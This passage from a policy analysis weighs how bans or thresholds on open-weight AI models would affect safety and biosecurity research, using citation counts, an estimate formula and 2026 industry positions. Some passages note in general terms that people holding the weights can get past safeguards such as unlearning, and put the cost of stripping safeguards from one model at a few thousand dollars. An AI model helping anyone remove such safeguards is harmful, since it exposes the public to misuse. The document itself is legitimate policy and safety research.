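| *America's AI Action Plan* | Government policy | Essential for academic research | Serious; calls for DNA screening and model testing |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Expert review of evidence | Significant | Growing evidence, but larger studies needed |
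| Singapore Consensus | Expert research agenda | Helps safety research; no estimate of how much | Urgent, with safeguards that people can get past |

The agreement between the two expert reports is weaker evidence than it may seem, because some of the same people worked on both and the reports are therefore not independent assessments of the value of open-weight research. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first report and sat on the steering committee of the second, the Singapore Consensus. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the Consensus and a member of the first report's writing group, and he helped lead some of the open-weight research that the Consensus cites. Their involvement did give both reports expert knowledge of the field.

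### Is there any measurement of the benefit?

None of the four texts measures the research benefit; they rely on examples, comments from interested organisations or expert judgement. The evidence on biological risk is also incomplete, but it includes randomised trials comparing people with and without access to a model. No similar comparison exists for safeguard research with and without open weights.

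Counting papers that use open models would overstate the benefit, because a researcher may choose Llama because it is free and familiar even though an API would have been enough. To make a useful estimate, an analyst would have to separate such studies from those that needed to inspect or change the weights, and then check whether an older model or structured access could have supported the second group. The analyst would also have to consider how much each study matters, since one experiment that shows a widely used safeguard doesn't work may matter more than dozens of papers that make small improvements to a benchmark score.

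NTIA recommended that the government support outside research on the risks of powerful models and ways to reduce them. It did not propose a way to track how much of that research depends on open weights. CSET, whose comment had drawn attention to the lack of data on this dependence, has since begun to measure it.

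## How much research would a restriction on new weights affect?

CSET's first count, *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, October 2025), covers things that scientists do with open models and could not do with closed ones. A second count, from 2026, measures how often AI safety research depends on the most capable models. Neither gives a separate figure for biosecurity, but both suggest that the effect of a restriction would depend heavily on which weights it covered.

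### What the two counts found

Miller and colleagues chose eight open model families, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, for their popularity and performance. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that mentioned it in the title or abstract. Of the 516 different papers, 242 used a model in a way that needed the weights. (The study's total of 258 counts some papers under more than one family.) They also reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found that 137 had used one.

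They sorted what the researchers did into eight uses:

| Need for weights | Uses |
|---|---|
| Always | Continuing a model's pretraining, compressing it, combining it with other models, modifying it in other ways, measuring how it runs on hardware |
| Mostly | Fine-tuning a model, examining its internals |
| None | Prompting |

Most research on safeguards inside a model, such as tests of unlearning and studies of refusal directions, falls in the middle row. Closed developers' APIs allow a little of this work. Miller and colleagues point out that developers could offer much more access, but that concerns about intellectual property and revenue discourage them. This research therefore depends on open weights partly because of company policy, and it would depend on them less if companies offered the kinds of controlled access that researchers have proposed.

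The study can't show what share of all research needs weights. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open model, and many of the other excluded papers mentioned a model without using it. The sample also favours popular models and well-cited papers, ends in 2024 and is not limited to safety research. Most of the open models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on one GPU or a small cluster.

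The 2026 analysis started with 521 papers and blog posts published from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of AI safety research. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how far each one's main result depended on the most capable models of its time, but left 44 unscored because there was too little evidence. The table compares all the scored work with the top quarter by citations per year.

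| Score | Meaning | All 477 | 96 most cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | The work needed no model, or a weaker one was enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but the main result also held on weaker ones | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | The result depended on frontier capability | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Only 13 contributions got the top score, but seven of those were among the most cited, so influential work evidently relies more on strong models. The use of strong models may not fully explain the citations, because the leading AI companies took part in 36.3% of the contributions with known affiliations and 52.0% of the most cited ones, and their papers may attract attention whichever models they use.

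The scores are approximate. The analyst checked ten by hand and agreed exactly with five. The other five differed by one point, and none involved the top score. When the language model rescored a sample of 100 under three differently worded sets of instructions, the share with the top score ranged from 0 to 5%. The scores are therefore reliable enough to show that dependence on frontier capability was rare in this published work, but not to establish that the true figure is 2.7%. The analysis also excludes the companies' unpublished work.

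In interpretability, 86.5% of contributions scored 1 or 2, while 62.5% of those on evaluations scored 3. In biosecurity, unlearning studies would probably score like interpretability work, and uplift trials like evaluations.

### From the counts to an estimate

The analyst also recorded which kinds of model 330 of the papers used. Of these papers, 297 (90%) used at least one open model: 25.8% used only open models, and 64.2% used both open and closed ones. Another 8.2% used only closed models through an API, and 1.8% used only a company's internal models.

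That 90% is an upper limit on how much of this research would have been different without open weights. Many of the papers would have needed only small changes. For example, a team that sent the same prompts to four closed models and two open ones could have left out the open ones. A restriction on new weights would affect even fewer papers, because it would not remove the models already in circulation.

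A better estimate would multiply four shares:

affected share = *u* × *w* × *n* × (1 − *s*)

Here *u* is the share of papers that use an open model, *w* is the share of those that need its weights, *n* is the share of those for which older weights would not suffice, and *s* is the share of the remaining papers that controlled access could support. Only *u* has been measured, at 0.90. If every paper that uses an open model needs the weights (*w* = 1) and controlled access supports none of them (*s* = 0), the scores give two rough values for *n*. The lower value, 0.027, counts only work that depended on frontier capability, and the higher, 0.356, also counts work that stronger models helped but that did not depend on them.

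0.90 × 1 × 0.027 × 1 ≈ 2.4%

0.90 × 1 × 0.356 × 1 ≈ 32%

On these assumptions, withholding only the newest models would have prevented about 2% of this research and weakened up to another 30%. The calculation treats the shares as independent, which they may not be. It probably also overstates the immediate effect, because the most capable models are usually closed already. At least nine of the 13 frontier-dependent contributions involved one of the leading AI companies, which can use its own models even if releases are restricted. But the calculation covers only the start of a restriction, and *n* would rise as the available weights got older.

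### How released models age

Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. A ban on new releases would therefore leave researchers with everything they had already downloaded. On Raschka's measure, the leading open model in December 2026 was about three months behind the best public closed one. If all open releases stopped then and closed models kept improving at the same pace, the best open model would be about 15 months behind after one year and 27 months behind after two.

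Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* argues that researchers and companies increasingly depend on each new Chinese release, which they use as a stronger base for their own work and as a source of synthetic data. Sequoia is an investment firm, and its argument is mainly about business. Safeguard researchers are often in much less of a hurry to switch to new models, and some still test unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023.

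A model's age seems to matter most when a new kind of model appears. In the 2026 analysis, the share of work that scored 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, probably because capable chat models had arrived. It then stayed between 61% and 65% through 2025, even though the best models improved a great deal. If open releases had stopped at the end of 2022, outside researchers would not have had Llama 2-Chat or the other chat models in which Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction. A halt at the end of 2023 would have harmed research less, at least for a while.

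The release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 was another such change. Closed reasoning models already existed, but R1's weights let outsiders read the full reasoning, record the activations behind it and alter both. Casper and colleagues cite work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an example of the independent safety research that followed. Many academic groups used smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, as Yang and colleagues did in their study of reasoning and refusal. R1 trailed the best closed models, but it gave outsiders a type of model whose internals they had not been able to study before.

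A halt to new open-weight releases would harm researchers less today than it would have in 2022, because they already have open models that chat, reason and work as agents. They would lose most when closed developers introduced a new type of model, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

Because models age, delaying their release is also an alternative to a permanent ban. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model too risky to release today may become safer to release as defences improve. A research group content with a three-year-old model would lose little by waiting a year for a newer one. However, the newer model would give an attacker just as much biological help after that year, so the delay reduces risk only if somebody uses the time to build defences.

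### Three possible restrictions

| Restriction | Research that could continue | Research that would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| No new open weights | Unlearning and refusal studies on existing models; filtering experiments that keep their models private | Studies of new kinds of model; outside checks on newly trained ones |
| No open weights above a biological capability threshold | Nearly all work on small models | Tests of whether safeguards reduce real harm |
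| One country's ban on Chinese models | Work abroad, and domestic work on other models | Repeating experiments on Qwen; testing models that attackers can still download |

A halt to all new open weights would do the most damage, but only if every major supplier took part. If only the United States stopped its developers from releasing weights, American researchers could still download Qwen and Kimi. But most projects that publish training data and code along with the weights, such as Olmo and Marin, are American, and Chinese releases wouldn't replace them because they seldom include the data. A national halt could therefore harm research on data filtering more than research on unlearning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the related argument that restrictions on access may reduce visibility without reducing risk in proportion.

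The effect of a biological threshold depends largely on where regulators set it. OpenAI's "High" threshold did not stop the release of gpt-oss, but a limit at the median expert's score on one of Reflection AI's pathogen tests would have blocked all 13 open models the company examined. Tse and colleagues favour stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because monitoring and access controls can reduce some of the risk from a closed model. They would consider a model's abilities together with who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could cope with an attack.

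Most versions of such a rule would leave small models available, and most published safeguard research could continue. The rule would remove the models that give people material help with weapons, so trials of whether safeguards reduce real harm would have to move inside companies or secure facilities. A threshold could also increase demand for some safeguards, because a developer whose model exceeded it would have a strong commercial reason to test whether filtering or deleting modules could bring the model below it.

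In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on Chinese models. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the US government had not imposed a blanket ban and was turning to narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases.

The older counts probably understate how much research now depends on Chinese models. Alibaba's two Qwen families account for only 17 of the 258 entries in the CSET study. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that WIRED examined more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found Qwen in more than 60 by US authors. But Lambert and Brand say that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By early 2026, Qwen appeared in most papers that used several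 model families. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). The Atlantic Council, a think tank, opposes a categorical ban, partly because American scientists use these models regularly.

American researchers could switch to American models without falling far behind. By Raschka's measure, the best of these trailed the best Chinese open model by 84 days in December 2026. Chinese models would be harder to replace as objects of study. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss relied on them for comparison. The US standards agency NIST identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the best open model at hacking, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). A ban with no exemption for research would prevent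 such tests.

Attackers could keep downloading the models despite a ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that stopping US businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in a CNBC interview reposted by Slashdot, called an outright ban on Chinese open models "ultimately impossible". The House committee describes how companies can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Scientists normally state which models they used, so a ban would be easier to enforce against them than against almost anyone else.

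China could also cut off the supply. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Researchers cannot count on closed models staying available either, whereas a model they have downloaded would keep running. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on 12 June the US Commerce Department required a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

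### Would the research still be needed?

Critics can object that some of this research solves a problem that open release creates. If nobody published weights, far fewer people could tamper with them, and much less would depend on tamper resistance. Counting every tamper-resistance paper as a benefit of open weights would then mean crediting open release for research on its own risks. Defenders of the research have four replies, some stronger than others.

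They can point out that thieves may steal closed weights, which would make tamper resistance matter for closed models too. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) warns that closed models "can be breached". But a group able to steal weights from a leading AI company could probably afford to undo today's safeguards. The House committee puts the cost of stripping them from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars in computing. Tamper resistance would help more if the thieves leaked the weights and people with less money and skill obtained them.

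The models already in circulation are a second reason to continue this research. Governments need to know what people can do with them after tampering, and researchers can measure that. But a new tamper-resistance method can't protect copies already downloaded, so this reason supports research on the models' dangers more than research on new defences.

Releases in other countries provide a better argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the wide spread of open models as inevitable. As long as some developers publish weights, other countries benefit if those developers know how to make their models safer, which they can learn from public research. The framework that Z.ai helped to write, for instance, draws on this literature. This argument would no longer apply if every country stopped releases, but there is no agreement to do so.

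Finally, much of the research was not mainly about open release. Li and colleagues, for example, designed RMU for closed models. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that closed developers frequently adopt safeguards first developed on open models, and that work on closed models also influences work on open ones, but it doesn't count the cases. The circularity objection is therefore strong for tamper resistance and very weak for research on refusal, hostile prompts or monitoring.

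### What developers wanted in 2026

More than 200 organisations signed the July letter, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. They conceded that developers lose control of published weights, but opposed prohibition, arguing that open weights let a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They also asked for public investment in computing, datasets and evaluation tools. Many of the signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run them, and many of the smaller signatories build products on free weights. Goodfire and EleutherAI, whose safety research depends on such models, also signed.

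Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei wrote that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and supported exempting less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. Such a rule would resemble the threshold policy and would not affect most safeguard research.

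Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could profit if the tests kept strong free competitors off the market. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that such safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Amodei replied that he had never aimed to protect US companies from competition. His proposal would also apply to Anthropic's own models, though a large company can afford the testing more easily than a small one.

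OpenAI, which publishes open models but earns most of its money from closed ones, took a less definite position. It signed the letter and called for a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly, but did not say how this would work for open releases. Thinking Machines Lab, which earns money from fine-tuning open models, rejected indiscriminate release in favour of its staged approach. The Chinese developer Z.ai accepted stricter thresholds for open models, which its own GLM models would have to meet.

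Amodei and the letter's signatories disagreed most directly about safeguards. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make them harder to develop. Outsiders with the weights discovered the main flaws in RMU and other unlearning methods, which supports the letter on finding weaknesses. But nobody has yet shown that a safeguard can withstand a determined person who holds the weights, so the research supports Amodei on making safeguards last.

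Amodei also questioned whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter argues that it does in cybersecurity, but does not mention biology. Amodei feared that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to produce and distribute even in the best case. He did not claim this was established, and wanted rigorous tests before release to settle it.
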